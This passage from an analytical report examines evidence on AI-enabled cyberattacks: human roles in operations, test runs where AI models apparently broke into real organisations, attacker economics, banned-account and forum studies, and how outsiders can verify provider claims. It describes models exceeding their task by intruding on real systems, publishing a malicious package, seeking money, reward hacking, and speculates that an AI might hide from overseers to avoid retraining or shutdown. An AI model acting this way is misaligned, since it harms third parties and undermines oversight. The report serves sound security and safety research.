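In all three cases, AI carried out most of the operation, but people chose the goal and benefited from the result. People may keep doing both for a long time, simply because criminals and spies want something for themselves. The presence of people in nearly every recorded case is therefore weak evidence that AI couldn't carry out an operation without them.

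### Break-ins with no operator

Accidents during testing offer better evidence, because nobody was directing the AI. In July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic searched its own records for similar incidents. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers 141,006 evaluation runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. Across six of them, Claude gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations.

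A misconfiguration gave the test environment a live internet connection that neither Anthropic nor its testing partner knew about. Claude was attempting capture-the-flag exercises against fictional targets, and it treated the real systems it came across as part of the exercise. It got into three organisations' systems by basic means, such as exploiting weak passwords. Anthropic reached two of the organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

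Six of the 141,006 runs involved break-ins, which is about one in 23,500, or 0.004 per cent. This proportion isn't a success rate and doesn't show that the break-ins were flukes, because the 141,006 runs weren't attempts to break into real organisations. They include runs in which Claude solved the exercise as intended, which give no evidence about whether it could have broken into a real company. The six runs weren't independent successes either, since four were repeats of the same exercise and reached the same organisation.

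The ratio also depends on how widely Anthropic searched. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) reports that the first search missed some relevant records, which contained a fourth incident from January 2026 and brought the total to seven runs. Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records of many kinds and found no further cases as serious. Seven in 481 million is about one in 69 million, nearly 3,000 times lower than the July figure, although the models' abilities hadn't changed.

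A useful rate would count only runs in which the model faced a similar situation. Anthropic built a simulation of the exercise that could not be solved within the permitted limits. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80 per cent of these runs, while the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30 per cent. These figures mostly measure how willing the models were to act, and a simulation may not predict behaviour on the real internet. Still, the gap between 0.004 and 80 per cent suggests that the original ratio is a poor guide to how the model behaves in such situations.

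### What the testers still supplied

The testers provided the goal, the computers, the tools and enough computing power for runs of 10 to 34 hours. They had also switched off the filters and monitoring that Anthropic applies to its public models, though the models kept their safety training. In one incident, the fictional target had the same name as a real company, which led Claude to attack the real one.

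In these runs, people didn't do most of what GTG-1002's operators had done. Nobody picked the real targets, approved the attacks or checked the results, and nobody said anything to the models during the runs. An internal research model that couldn't reach its fictional target scanned about 9,000 real systems until it found one it could break into. This is evidence that a model can find a weak target for itself, but not that it could have broken into any particular one of the 9,000.

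Money and identity were obstacles in Mythos 5's run. The model decided to publish a malicious software package in a public library, which required an account. About 1,300 of the run's 1,881 actions came between that decision and the package's publication, and many were attempts to register. The model looked for a phone number and tried to get money to pay for one, but failed. It eventually found a way to register without paying. Fifteen real systems then installed the package, and login details from one of them gave the model access to a security company's database.

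A human accomplice could have provided a phone number or a few dollars in minutes and saved the model much of that effort. In a case like GTG-1002, investigators wouldn't see an AI struggle to get these things, because the operators would already have supplied them. The investigators might conclude that the AI needed human help, when it would only have taken longer without it.

The testers also wrongly told the models that everything was a simulation. This resembles GTG-1002's cover story, although nobody intended it as one. When Anthropic replayed part of the Mythos 5 run and told the model unambiguously that the target was live on the public internet, it never continued with its original route, though in 22 per cent of replays it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. Weaker hints made the model more likely to mention that the target might be real, but hardly changed its actions.

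Anthropic said in July that the models attacked because they believed the targets were simulated. In September it withdrew that explanation and concluded that the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. Under either explanation, the premise affected whether the models would attack but not their ability to do so.

These runs set only a modest lower bound on autonomous capability. The models broke into weakly protected systems and in some cases took data. They didn't extort anyone or sell anything, but nobody asked them to. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that OpenAI's agents coordinated for several days in the Hugging Face incident.

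The runs also can't show that GTG-1002's operators were unnecessary, because they involved newer models than the one GTG-1002 used. The earliest incident happened four months after Anthropic detected the espionage campaign and involved a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.6. GTG-1002's model may have needed people for tasks that its successors could do alone.

### When people make the results worse

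So far the human contribution has been either useful or superfluous, but it can also be harmful. The main historical evidence is the earlier meta-analysis *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which covered experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the human and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. People tended to worsen the results of an AI that was stronger than they were.

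One team in that collection used the same design for several tasks, with an AI that was right 73 per cent of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55 per cent of the time alone and 69 per cent with the AI's advice, so they would have done better to accept every suggestion. People identifying birds were right 81 per cent of the time alone and 90 per cent with the AI. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to overrule the AI.

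This could apply to the approvals in an operation like GTG-1002's. A skilled operator would stop blunders, but an unskilled one might block good plans and let bad ones through. Anthropic says some affiliates of the extortion group ShinyHunters didn't understand the networks they were attacking and left the details to the AI. That may be the best policy for such operators. The biology novices described earlier likewise tended to score higher when they deferred to the models.

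There are two reasons not to apply the average penalty to real attacks. First, in over 95 per cent of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, a person received the AI's advice and then made the final decision. Second, GTG-15001 gave text to Claude and video to people, and only three experiments assigned separate parts of the task in advance like this. Their combined result was slightly positive, but far too uncertain to rely on.

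The meta-analysis also included only tasks that the human and the AI could each attempt alone. A fraud that needs thousands of simultaneous conversations and a live face on demand would have been excluded because neither could run it alone. The meta-analysis therefore doesn't cover such partnerships, which are among the most worrying for misuse.

The 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues shows a similar loss in almost entirely different studies, so generative AI hasn't removed the problem. In the update, crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay, benefited less from AI than other participants. A criminal with money at stake may be more like the other participants, though the crowdworker result was exploratory and the groups differed in other ways.

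The hacking contest is closer to real attacks, and the effect of human involvement there depended on the people and the task. Tang and colleagues found that many teams had planned to work alongside the AI but started handing it whole challenges under time pressure. Experts gave it technical detail and did well, while less experienced players often repeated the same request, hoping for a better answer. The autonomous agents generally beat the human teams, except at reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). A person who would hinder an agent on a cryptography problem could therefore still help it with reverse engineering.

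### When an upper bound is defensible

A recorded operation can set an upper bound on what the same AI would have achieved alone, but only if the people involved took over just the steps they did better than the AI, and their efforts to conceal the operation didn't limit what the AI could do. The bound then applies to that model, with that scaffolding, against those targets.

GTG-1002 partly meets these conditions. The operators left Claude to work for hours at a time, and their checks removed at least some fabricated results. Under the same restrictions but with nobody reviewing its work, Claude would probably have managed no more than the handful of intrusions that Anthropic confirmed against those 30 organisations in September 2025.

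Claude may have been capable of more at the time than the campaign showed, because some of the restrictions it worked under made the work harder. The operators hid the purpose of the attack by giving Claude tasks that looked legitimate in isolation. An agent that knew the overall aim might have planned better and wasted less effort. Anthropic also banned the accounts as it found them, so the campaign may have ended before the operators had done all they could. Without these obstacles, the same model might have done better alone than it did with its operators' help.

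For GTG-20006, we can't set an upper bound on what Claude could do alone, since Anthropic reports neither how many attacks failed nor how often the operators had to step in. For GTG-15001, a bound is defensible on one point. Claude alone would almost certainly have been less successful at convincing users that the apps were genuine, because it couldn't supply the live proof that the hired workers did. The case doesn't bound how well Claude could sustain a deceptive text conversation, which it already did mostly alone.

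The claim that misuse cases overstate what AI can do alone is therefore strongest for operations that depend on live human contact, judging the value of stolen information, or turning access into money. It is weakest for break-ins to poorly protected systems, which newer models have carried out without an operator. Any estimate of how much human help mattered should also be dated, because the work left to humans can change within months. GTG-1002's operators had to check Claude's findings themselves in September 2025, but by the following spring a lone hacktivist was using AI agents to check other models' findings.

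## What attackers want and what they leave unused

Testers use a model's hacking ability because the test requires it, while attackers use it only where it is cheaper, faster or less risky than their existing methods. Evaluations may therefore reveal an ability months before anyone misuses it, and some abilities may never appear in real attacks.

### A capable model that nobody uses

Let V be the value of a successful attack to the attacker, p the probability of success and c the cost of an attempt. Let q be the probability of getting caught and L the resulting loss, such as a closed account or a prison sentence. If the subscript 1 stands for AI and 0 for an older method, an attacker who cares only about expected profit will prefer AI when

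p₁V − c₁ − q₁L > p₀V − c₀ − q₀L

provided that the left-hand side is also above zero, because the attacker could always do nothing.

Suppose a criminal sells access to small companies' networks for $300 each. An AI agent gets in 60 per cent of the time and costs $168 per attempt, the median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs against Zero Energy. Each attempt also carries a 2 per cent chance that the AI provider will notice and close accounts worth $1,000. A ready-made script gets in only 3 per cent of the time, but it costs $1 per attempt and carries no such risk. All these figures except the $168 are invented. On average, the criminal would lose $8 per company with the AI agent ($180 − $168 − $20) and make $8 with the script ($9 − $1).

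A laboratory would correctly report that the AI succeeds 20 times as often as the script, but this criminal would still not use it. Small changes could reverse that decision. The AI would earn more than the script if access sold for more than about $328. If the cost of a run halved, the AI would earn $76 per company, more than nine times as much as the script, with no change in its ability. A sudden rise in misuse can therefore result from a price cut as easily as from a better model.

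Criminals can also cut the cost of AI by stealing access to it. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* describes an attacker who used a leaked access token to set up AI services inside a victim's cloud account, so the victim paid for the computing. It also cites Google's finding that underground prices for stolen AI accounts and developer credentials more than doubled in 2026. Rising demand could explain the increase, as could AI companies getting better at shutting down stolen accounts.

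### Exploitable and exploited flaws

Security researchers have long seen the same gap between what attackers could do and what they actually do. Software makers and researchers publish newly found flaws in a shared catalogue called CVE. Cyentia Institute's *A Visual Exploration of Exploitation in the Wild* found evidence that attackers had exploited only about 6 per cent of the 237,687 published flaws it covered. *Vulnerability Abundance* (2026) cites a figure of 2.6 per cent for 2019, and predicts that the share will keep falling as researchers find more flaws that attackers don't use.

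Attackers have little reason to adopt a new method while an old one works. According to the Cyentia Institute, 38 per cent of exploitation attempts target flaws more than ten years old.

Researchers' demonstrations have also been a poor guide to attackers' choices. *My Software has a Vulnerability, should I worry?* (2013) compared several databases with attacks recorded by the security company Symantec. A proof-of-concept exploit, which demonstrates that an attack is possible, was not a reliable sign that attackers were using the flaw. Attackers were much more likely to be using flaws included in attack kits sold on black markets. CIO Dive reports a similar gap for 2025, when researchers tracked exploit code for about 10,500 flaws but attackers exploited less than 1 per cent of flaws. AI had generated much of the new code, and a lot of it didn't work.

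Attackers seem to exploit flaws found by AI about as rarely as other flaws. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, a report by the security company VulnCheck, Garrity (2026) traced 1,061 flaws credited to AI-assisted discovery and found confirmed attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3 per cent. Across flaws of all kinds, the number newly exploited in the first half of 2026 was 1.4 per cent of the number published. Anthropic reported more than 23,000 findings from Project Glasswing, its programme for finding flaws with Mythos Preview. Only 126 had become published entries, and attackers had exploited one.

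Garrity concludes that AI's abilities in this area have been overhyped relative to the evidence. But the share of flaws exploited reflects what attackers did after publication, when defenders could also act, so it is weak evidence of how well AI finds flaws. The share was also measured early. The Cyentia Institute found that half of the flaws attackers eventually exploit are first attacked within 139 days, and many of the AI-found flaws were newer than that. Garrity acknowledges this delay.

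The share of published flaws that attackers exploit can fall even as the number they exploit rises. Garrity's count of exploited flaws rose by 10 per cent over the previous six months, while publications rose by 45 per cent. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* shows publications rising from 4,275 in January 2026 to 17,004 in October, so attackers could exploit many more flaws this year and still use a smaller share of those published.

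We can't infer from the parallel what fraction of AI's dangerous abilities attackers use, because each flaw is a weakness in one product, whereas a model that can find and exploit flaws can do so in many.

### What 832 banned accounts were doing

The most detailed figures on attackers' use of AI come from Anthropic. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analysed 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026. Automated safeguards and human investigators had identified the accounts, and the researchers chose those with enough detail to classify, so the sample isn't random. The researchers summarised each account's activity and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, which gave 13,873 observations, or about 17 per account.

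Most people wanted help with preparation. Of the 832 accounts, 574 (69 per cent) used Claude to develop tools, mainly malware, and 65 per cent used it to disguise files or code. Only 54 (6.5 per cent) used it for lateral movement, which means going from one machine to another inside a victim's network.

This doesn't show that Claude was bad at lateral movement. People who never got into a network had no reason to ask for help with it, and those who did get in may have had older tools that worked well enough. Some may also have switched to a different model at that stage, and Anthropic couldn't see that use.

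Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up marks for the actor's threat profile, the model's contribution and the actual or potential impact. Traditional risk formulas multiply their factors, so a zero on any of them makes the total zero. Guru and colleagues chose addition so that someone who had built working malware but hadn't yet used it would still attract attention. If the three parts carried equal weight, a person with 80 per cent of the marks on the first two and none for impact would score 53. The score measures how worrying a case is, and Guru and colleagues say it doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed.

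The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33 per cent in the first six months to 56 per cent in the second. Over the same period, tool development became less common, and activities that imply the attacker is already inside a network, such as listing its user accounts, became more common.

Better detection may explain part of the rise, as Guru and colleagues acknowledge. To explain all of it, Anthropic's ability to catch riskier accounts would have had to improve about two and a half times as much as its ability to catch low-risk ones. Closer investigation could also have raised the scores, because new findings tend to add to them. However, the median account used 16 techniques in both halves of the year, which suggests that investigators weren't just recording more about each one. Some of the rise is therefore probably real, but worrying behaviour among the accounts Anthropic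 caught could have increased without any increase in successful attacks.

The study also bears on whether unskilled misusers make AI look weak. Guru and colleagues removed technical sophistication from the risk score and compared it with the rest of the score. The correlation was 0.28, so differences in skill account for only about 8 per cent of the variation in the rest. In this sample, low skill did not prevent people from using Claude in dangerous ways. But we can't infer that unskilled attackers succeed as often as skilled ones, because the score doesn't measure success. The selection of accounts may also have weakened the correlation, if unskilled people who made no progress left too little detail for Anthropic to classify.

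The number of techniques an account used was also a poor guide to its risk. GTG-1002, the espionage group behind the 2025 campaign, received the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, while several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because it had built scaffolding that let Claude chain those techniques together. Most of the other attackers had access to similar models but hadn't built anything comparable.

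### What criminals tell each other

Anthropic's sample contains only people who misused Claude, so it can't show how many criminals tried AI and gave up. Underground forums are a better source of evidence on this. Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*, searched the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's collection of forum posts for discussions of AI and found 97,895 threads from November 2022 to December 2025. They read about 3,200 of these closely and later added a smaller sample running to July 2026.

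They found a lot of interest in AI but little disruption. Beginners got more from ready-made scripts than from chatbots. Skilled users mostly used chatbots for ordinary programming help, where they would previously have searched the web for an error message. One user told another that they seemed to be wasting computing power on a fairly simple problem, the same reasoning as in the inequality above.

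AI caught on most in schemes that earn very little per item and already relied on automation, such as junk websites that carry advertising, social media bots and some romance scams. Even there, wider use of AI reduced profits. Website operators complained of falling revenue as people asked chatbots instead of searching the web, and some romance scammers believed they were losing potential victims to AI companions.

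Hughes and colleagues argue that laboratory studies are a poor guide to what criminals will adopt. They compare such studies to researchers' demonstrations of Rowhammer, a complex attack on computer memory that criminals largely ignore. This is a good argument about what criminals will do but a weaker one about capability, because criminals may ignore a method that works.

Criminals also leave unused some abilities that they want, because safeguards make them hard to reach. From late 2024, forum members found it increasingly hard to get round the restrictions on mainstream models, and methods that worked often stopped working within days. This made AI harder to use even for people who eventually succeeded.

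In 2026 forum users adopted Claude in large numbers, but again mostly for general programming. Many users announced that they had finished a project with AI, then complained that they couldn't make money from it. Hughes and colleagues advise governments and industry not to panic.

### Google's reports and the disagreement over adoption

The September edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes how a criminal group called TeamPCP used an AI coding chatbot and a set of written instructions to plan, build and run a mass theft of login credentials in less than six hours. CyberInsider, a security news site, reports that the AI agents corrected errors as they went and that the operation collected thousands of credentials. The techniques weren't new, and at that point Google had not seen attackers use AI to find and exploit zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) from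 start to finish without people.

In November, Google reported an attack that its analysts believe was the first to run from start to finish without human involvement. *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) describes a system that monitors widely used software for security updates, identifies what each update fixes, and writes and launches an attack on systems that haven't installed it. Data on the attackers' server suggested that the targets were French media, entertainment and education websites.

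This is consistent with the September statement, because an attack based on a published fix is easier than one that requires finding an unknown flaw. But the claim that nobody had reported a fully autonomous attack, still current earlier in 2026, is now out of date. People were still involved before the attack, since a configuration file had instructions for the system's user on where to enter the access keys for the AI models.

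The table sets the three bodies of evidence side by side.

| | Banned Claude accounts | Open forums | Google's threat reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latest data | March 2026 | July 2026 | November 2026 |
| People covered | Hackers whom Anthropic caught | Anyone who posts publicly | Criminals and state groups that Google tracks |
| Commonest or most notable use | Developing malware and other tools | General programming, bots and fraud | Automated campaigns and intrusions |
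| Unskilled attackers | More of them using AI in live operations | Little benefit over ready-made scripts | AI gives small groups the reach of much larger ones |
| AI agents | 80 per cent of accounts used Claude's coding agent | Mostly routine administration and bots | In at least one case, ran the whole intrusion |

The disagreement is sharpest over unskilled attackers and agents. Part of it arises because the studies count different people. Forum users include many hobbyists and small-time fraudsters, whereas Guru and colleagues' sample includes only accounts whose owners did something serious enough to be banned. If 1 per cent of cybercriminals were using agents in live attacks, a forum study could reasonably call adoption marginal while an AI company found many cases.

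The forum data also end four months before Google reported the automated attack. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge that they can't see invitation-only groups or people who communicate privately. They argue that if AI were transforming hacking, they would expect forum members to be selling tools and sharing guides. This is reasonable, but less persuasive now that free attack frameworks exist. Otto reports that Google has seen attackers use two of them, PentAGI and CAIRN, against an American aerospace organisation and targets in Asia. There are also signs of the market Hughes and colleagues looked for. Since January 2026, the security company Sophos has seen more offers to hire or work with people who can put AI to criminal use.

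On balance, the forum study is the best evidence on ordinary cybercriminals up to mid-2026, and Google's reports are better evidence of what the most capable attackers have begun to do. Neither gives the proportion of attacks that depend on AI.

### What persistence can reveal

Motive can also bring out abilities that a test misses, because an attacker who badly wants one result can keep trying for months.

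The automated system that Google described in November is suited to this because it can wait for favourable opportunities. Suppose such a system could turn only one software update in 50 into a working attack. A test with ten updates would produce no working attacks 82 per cent of the time. Left running until it had examined 500 updates, the system would produce about ten.

Attackers can also tolerate a failure rate that would look terrible in an evaluation, because if they can test each exploit with little effort, they need only one to work. After the makers of PHP, a programming language used by many websites, fixed two flaws on 21 October 2026, hundreds of supposed exploits appeared within days. Otto reports that most of them didn't work and that AI had probably written them.

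Google counted 22 zero-days that attackers exploited in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. We can't tell from these counts how many involved AI, but the increase is what we would expect if persistent attackers were finding uses for better models.

### Money, secrets and mass harm

Criminals who want money mostly reveal model abilities that take little effort to use and work on many victims. They tend to abandon difficult targets, as the firewall attacker did, so their attacks are weak evidence of how a model would perform against strong defences. They also provide little evidence about abilities with no obvious buyer. A model might be able to disrupt a water treatment plant, for example, but criminals who could make the same money from an insurance company would have no reason to try it, because it would attract far more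 police attention.

State groups value secrets and influence, and they may spend heavily on a single target. SecurityWeek's *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (2026) describes Chinese and Iranian groups using AI to research targets, translate deceptive messages and write malware. Such groups often have more to lose from discovery than a criminal does. According to Otto, the automated tools in Google's November report sacrifice stealth for speed and leave obvious traces. A criminal may accept that, but a spy who needs to stay in a network for years probably won't. States may also save their best methods for a crisis, so the public record may understate what they can do with AI. State and criminal aims overlap, as with a North Korean group that uses AI to help steal cryptocurrency.

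People who want to kill or injure as many others as possible care little about profit and may not fear punishment. In the inequality, V is enormous and L may hardly matter to them, so even a small chance of success could seem worth taking. Such people are rare, and many lack money or skill. Because they are rare, the lack of recorded cases is weak evidence of safety. If ten people a year tried to use AI for mass harm, and each had a 5 per cent chance of getting far enough for investigators to notice, about 60 per cent of years would have no recorded case.

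### What an autonomous system would pursue

For this comparison, an AI system has something like a motive if its training or instructions lead it to pursue some outcomes over others, whether or not it has human feelings.

The known incidents don't fit any of the three human types well. The Hugging Face break-in helped OpenAI's models cheat on a test, and Otto notes that it didn't appear to be aimed at specific targets. Gizmodo contrasts "mindless, reward-hacking bots" with human hackers. Reward hacking means pursuing a high score by unintended means. Anthropic's models broke into real companies while trying to complete an exercise.

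Even so, such a system could need some of the same things a criminal does. Mythos 5 looked for money during its run to get a phone number for registering an account. A system with a longer task might seek money, computing power or login details for similar reasons, and many of the techniques criminals favour would then be useful to it.

In the example at the start of this section, the criminal didn't use the AI because each attempt lost $8. An autonomous system with a computing budget and an instruction to get into that company might not care about the loss, and it would succeed 60 per cent of the time. Criminals' lack of interest in an ability is therefore weak evidence that an autonomous system wouldn't use it.

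Prison would not deter an AI system. But if the system had aims that its developers would oppose, discovery could lead them to retrain it or shut it down, so it would have a reason for secrecy much like a spy's. In that case, the espionage cases would be a better model for its behaviour than the noisy attacks that criminals tolerate. A system that was only trying to finish a task might make no effort to hide. The incidents so far look more like this, though investigators are more likely to find systems that don't hide.

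## Who can check the claims

Most public evidence of AI misuse comes from the companies whose models criminals and spies used, and most test results come from the same companies or from testers they gave access to. An outsider checking a claim needs to know whether the event happened, which model was involved, what the model did, what people did, and what would have happened without AI. The table shows how well each kind of evidence could answer those questions for someone with full access to it, which few outsiders have.

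| Evidence | Did it happen? | Which model? | What did the model do? | What did people do? | What would have happened without AI? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider logs | The requests, yes; the damage, often not | Yes, for the provider's own models | Yes, on that provider's service | Only what they typed | No |
| Victim forensics | Yes | Rarely | Shows the actions, but not who took them | Shows the actions, but not who took them | No |
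| Traces in code | The code exists, but perhaps nobody used it | Sometimes, if the code calls a named model | Probably wrote some of the code | Very little | No |
| System cards | On the developer's word | Yes | A score, usually without the full record | The setup, if the developer describes it | Only with a comparison group |
| Third-party tests | Yes, with a second witness | Yes | Yes, if the tester keeps full records | Yes, because the tester controls it | Only with a comparison group |

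Provider logs are the best evidence of what a model did, but they don't show what happens elsewhere. They also contain claims that the provider can't check. In its September 2026 report, Anthropic describes extortionists who claimed they could control electric-car chargers in customers' homes, and an election-manipulation platform whose dashboards counted millions of views. The company says it couldn't verify the view counts.

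Victims see the damage but rarely the AI's part in it, though investigators who know more about the attacker can sometimes tell what the AI contributed. *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an AI-generated summary from the OECD's incident monitor, describes one such case. The attacker's autonomous attacks failed at authentication barriers, but the same person stole data through manual attacks. Someone who knew only that the attacker used AI and that data was stolen might easily have attributed the theft to the AI.

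Traces in code can suggest that a model wrote it, but little else. In May 2026 Google reported stopping a criminal group that planned to exploit an unknown flaw in a popular administration tool. OECD's *Google Thwarts First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit Attempt* (2026) lists textbook-style comments and coding patterns typical of AI among the signs of AI authorship. It also describes an attempt to have AI find the flaw autonomously. Comments in a finished program can't show whether a person or a model found the flaw, and attackers can delete them or have a model tidy up code that a person wrote.

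### The dispute over GTG-1002

The argument over Anthropic's November 2025 report on GTG-1002, an espionage campaign in which the company said Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work, centred on these limits. The report contained no indicators of compromise. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, complained that it gave defenders nothing to act on and that the techniques were "all off-the-shelf things which have existing detections" (CyberScoop, *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*). In another post, he took the missing indicators as a strong sign that the company didn't want to be called out (BleepingComputer, *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt*, 2025). BleepingComputer asked Anthropic for technical information and got no answer.

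Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that the company had shared indicators with technology firms, research labs and others under information-sharing agreements, but didn't want to make them public. His colleague Logan Graham said the same under oath at a U.S. House hearing in December 2025. Some outsiders could therefore have checked parts of the account, but everyone else has to trust that the recipients did so and would have reported any problems.

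Later references to the campaign add less support than their number suggests. The campaign's entry in MITRE's catalogue of attackers' methods cites one source for all the techniques it lists. The AI Incident Database lists many press articles about the campaign, but articles that repeat Anthropic's account don't corroborate it.

Beaumont was right that the public couldn't verify the report. His inference about Anthropic's motives is weaker, because a company might also withhold indicators to protect victims or an ongoing investigation.

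Other critics doubted the degree of autonomy. In Ars Technica's *Researchers question Anthropic claim that AI-assisted attack was 90% autonomous* (2025), Dan Tentler of the security company Phobos Group asked why models would give attackers what they want 90 per cent of the time when other users get flattery and refusals. His suspicion was fair, but it wasn't evidence about the campaign, and GTG-1002 had built a framework that most users don't have. His argument is also less persuasive now that newer models have taken over simulated networks without help.

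Ars Technica also asked whether the group would have broken into more of its roughly 30 targets with conventional methods. Anthropic has published nothing that answers this. Its closest evidence is an estimate, which Graham called preliminary, that one operator with Claude did the work of a ten-person team. That is a guess about labour saved and doesn't measure how many break-ins ten people would have managed.

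Anthropic and its critics disagree less about the human role than headlines made it seem. Klein said that people built the framework and that this was the hardest part of the system. He also said a person had to review Claude's first findings before it could test the targets' defences, which is why the company hadn't called the operation fully automatic.

The disagreement persists partly because the 80 to 90 per cent figure has referred to different things. Anthropic applied it to the tactical work in its full report and to the whole campaign in its web summary. In his oral testimony, Graham applied it to work that had previously required humans. These shares could differ greatly. Suppose Claude did 85 per cent of the tactical work, which took 100 units of effort, and people spent another 50 units building the framework and choosing targets. Claude's share of the whole campaign would then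 be only 57 per cent.

The web summary also said at first that Claude made thousands of requests per second. Anthropic corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second. Anthropic had inferred autonomy partly from the volume of requests, and no outsider had the logs needed to catch the mistake.

Other people then introduced more errors. CyberScoop reported in its opening paragraph that the hackers had breached at least 30 organisations, although Anthropic had confirmed only a handful of successes. At the hearing, a subcommittee chairman said that attacks could now run with "little to no human interaction", but Graham wrote in testimony for the same hearing that the attack "still fundamentally required a human operator" at various points.

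Jen Easterly, a former head of the American government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the campaign but listed what remained unknown, including which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard tools, where the model had made things up, and how often people had to step in. On the last point, the web summary gives a rough figure of "perhaps 4-6 critical decision points" per hacking campaign, which the full report leaves out. If each target counts as a campaign, that is at most about 180 decisions, an unknown number of which were refusals.

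### What indicators can confirm

Anthropic's September 2026 report gave indicators for many of its cases, including the internet addresses that attackers connected from, the domains they controlled and the Telegram groups they used. This answers much of Beaumont's complaint for those cases. A company that finds one of the addresses in its records, on the right dates, has good reason to think the reported operation reached it.

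Indicators provide almost no information about how much of the work Claude did. Suppose a real operation would leave a listed address in a victim's records 80 per cent of the time, and the address would appear there by coincidence 0.1 per cent of the time. Finding it then multiplies the odds that the operation was real by 800. But the address is equally likely to appear whether Claude did 30 per cent of the work or 90 per cent, so finding it doesn't change the relative odds of those two accounts.

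Timestamps help slightly more, because several actions per second rule out a person typing each command, but an ordinary script can work that fast without any AI. To establish who did what, an investigator would need the model's requests and replies, the attackers' software, and some record of what the operators did elsewhere. A provider could show the requests and replies to an independent auditor without publishing them. Investigators usually get the rest only by luck, as when the firewall attacker left working notes on an open server.

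Independent evidence can also confirm only part of a claim. In one of the Russian state-media cases, a post on the X account of the news outlet Sputnik Africa matched, word for word, text that Claude had generated. Anyone can look up the post, but only Anthropic holds the original output. Microsoft's report on a Russian group's method of stealing data supports Anthropic's account of the method, but not its account of what Claude did.

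### What a tally of incidents can show

The broadest public collection of cases in these sources is *AI Hacking Incidents*, which listed 289 reported attacks as of 17 November 2026, going back to January 2023. The security writer Daniel Miessler compiles it from published reports. He acknowledges in *Who's Hacking With AI, and What They're Using* (2026) that it has missed some attacks and got others wrong. The site grades each entry by the strength of the evidence that attackers used AI.

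| Grade | Incidents | What earns it |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed | 146 | The AI provider, the victim, a government or the main investigator states that attackers used AI, with evidence such as logs or recovered prompts |
| Strong | 110 | A credible security firm or agency infers AI use from traces such as AI-written code |
| Suspected | 33 | AI use is plausible, but the evidence is thin, second-hand or an attacker's own claim |

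The "confirmed" grade covers only the use of AI. A separate label records how much of the attack the AI ran, with 25 incidents labelled as autonomous, 67 as semi-autonomous and 197 as assisting a human. An incident can therefore have a confirmed grade and a doubtful autonomy label. A provider's statement backed by its own logs is enough for a confirmed grade, even if nobody else has seen the logs.

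Only 119 of the entries name the model. Seven in ten entries (201) have just one independent publisher, so each depends on a single organisation's report being accurate. Another 57 have at least two independent publishers, and 31 are known only through an incident database.

The site recorded 27 incidents in 2024, 80 in 2025 and 177 in 2026 up to mid-November. As stated on the site, these are counts of published reports, and they can't be read as rates of attack. If there were 8,000 AI-assisted attacks in both 2025 and 2026, but the share written up rose from 1 per cent to 2.2 per cent, the count would rise from 80 to 176 with no increase in attacks. The entries also vary enormously in size, since a single faked phone call and a campaign against dozens of organisations each count as one incident.

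The site also doesn't count attacks made without AI, so it can't show what share of all attacks involve it. Among the incidents it records, the share in which AI itself carried out attack work rose from 16 per cent in 2025 to 45 per cent in 2026. The true share probably rose too, because models improved and free attack frameworks spread. The size of the rise is less certain, because companies and journalists are more likely to write about an autonomous attack than about a criminal who had a chatbot fix a script.

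### Two false alarms

In August 2025 the Slovak security company ESET announced that it had discovered PromptLock, which it called the first known AI-powered ransomware (malicious software that locks or steals files for payment). According to ESET (2025), the program used a freely available language model to write malicious scripts while running and determined automatically whether to steal or encrypt files.

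Researchers at New York University built PromptLock to show that a language model could run a whole ransomware attack, and ESET found it after they uploaded it to VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning site, as iTnews' *Academic researchers created AI-powered "PromptLock" ransomware* explains. On 3 September ESET added a note that the academics had contacted it. NYU Tandon's *The crazy, true story behind the first AI-powered ransomware* says that the program won't work outside a laboratory.

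ESET had called PromptLock a proof of concept from the start, and its analysis of the code was correct. People were confused about where the code came from and whether anybody had used it on a victim. Nobody can determine either from a file on a scanning site. By then the story had spread, and Infosecurity Magazine was among the outlets that had to add a correction.

The other false alarm was the claim that 80 per cent of ransomware attacks were AI-driven, made by Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues (2025) in *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, a working paper from the MIT Sloan School of Management. The underlying claim, as quoted in Briefly's *MIT Sloan shelves paper about AI-driven ransomware*, was that 80.83 per cent of ransomware events in 2024 "were attributed to threat actors utilizing AI". Two of the paper's four authors worked for Safe Security, a cybersecurity company.

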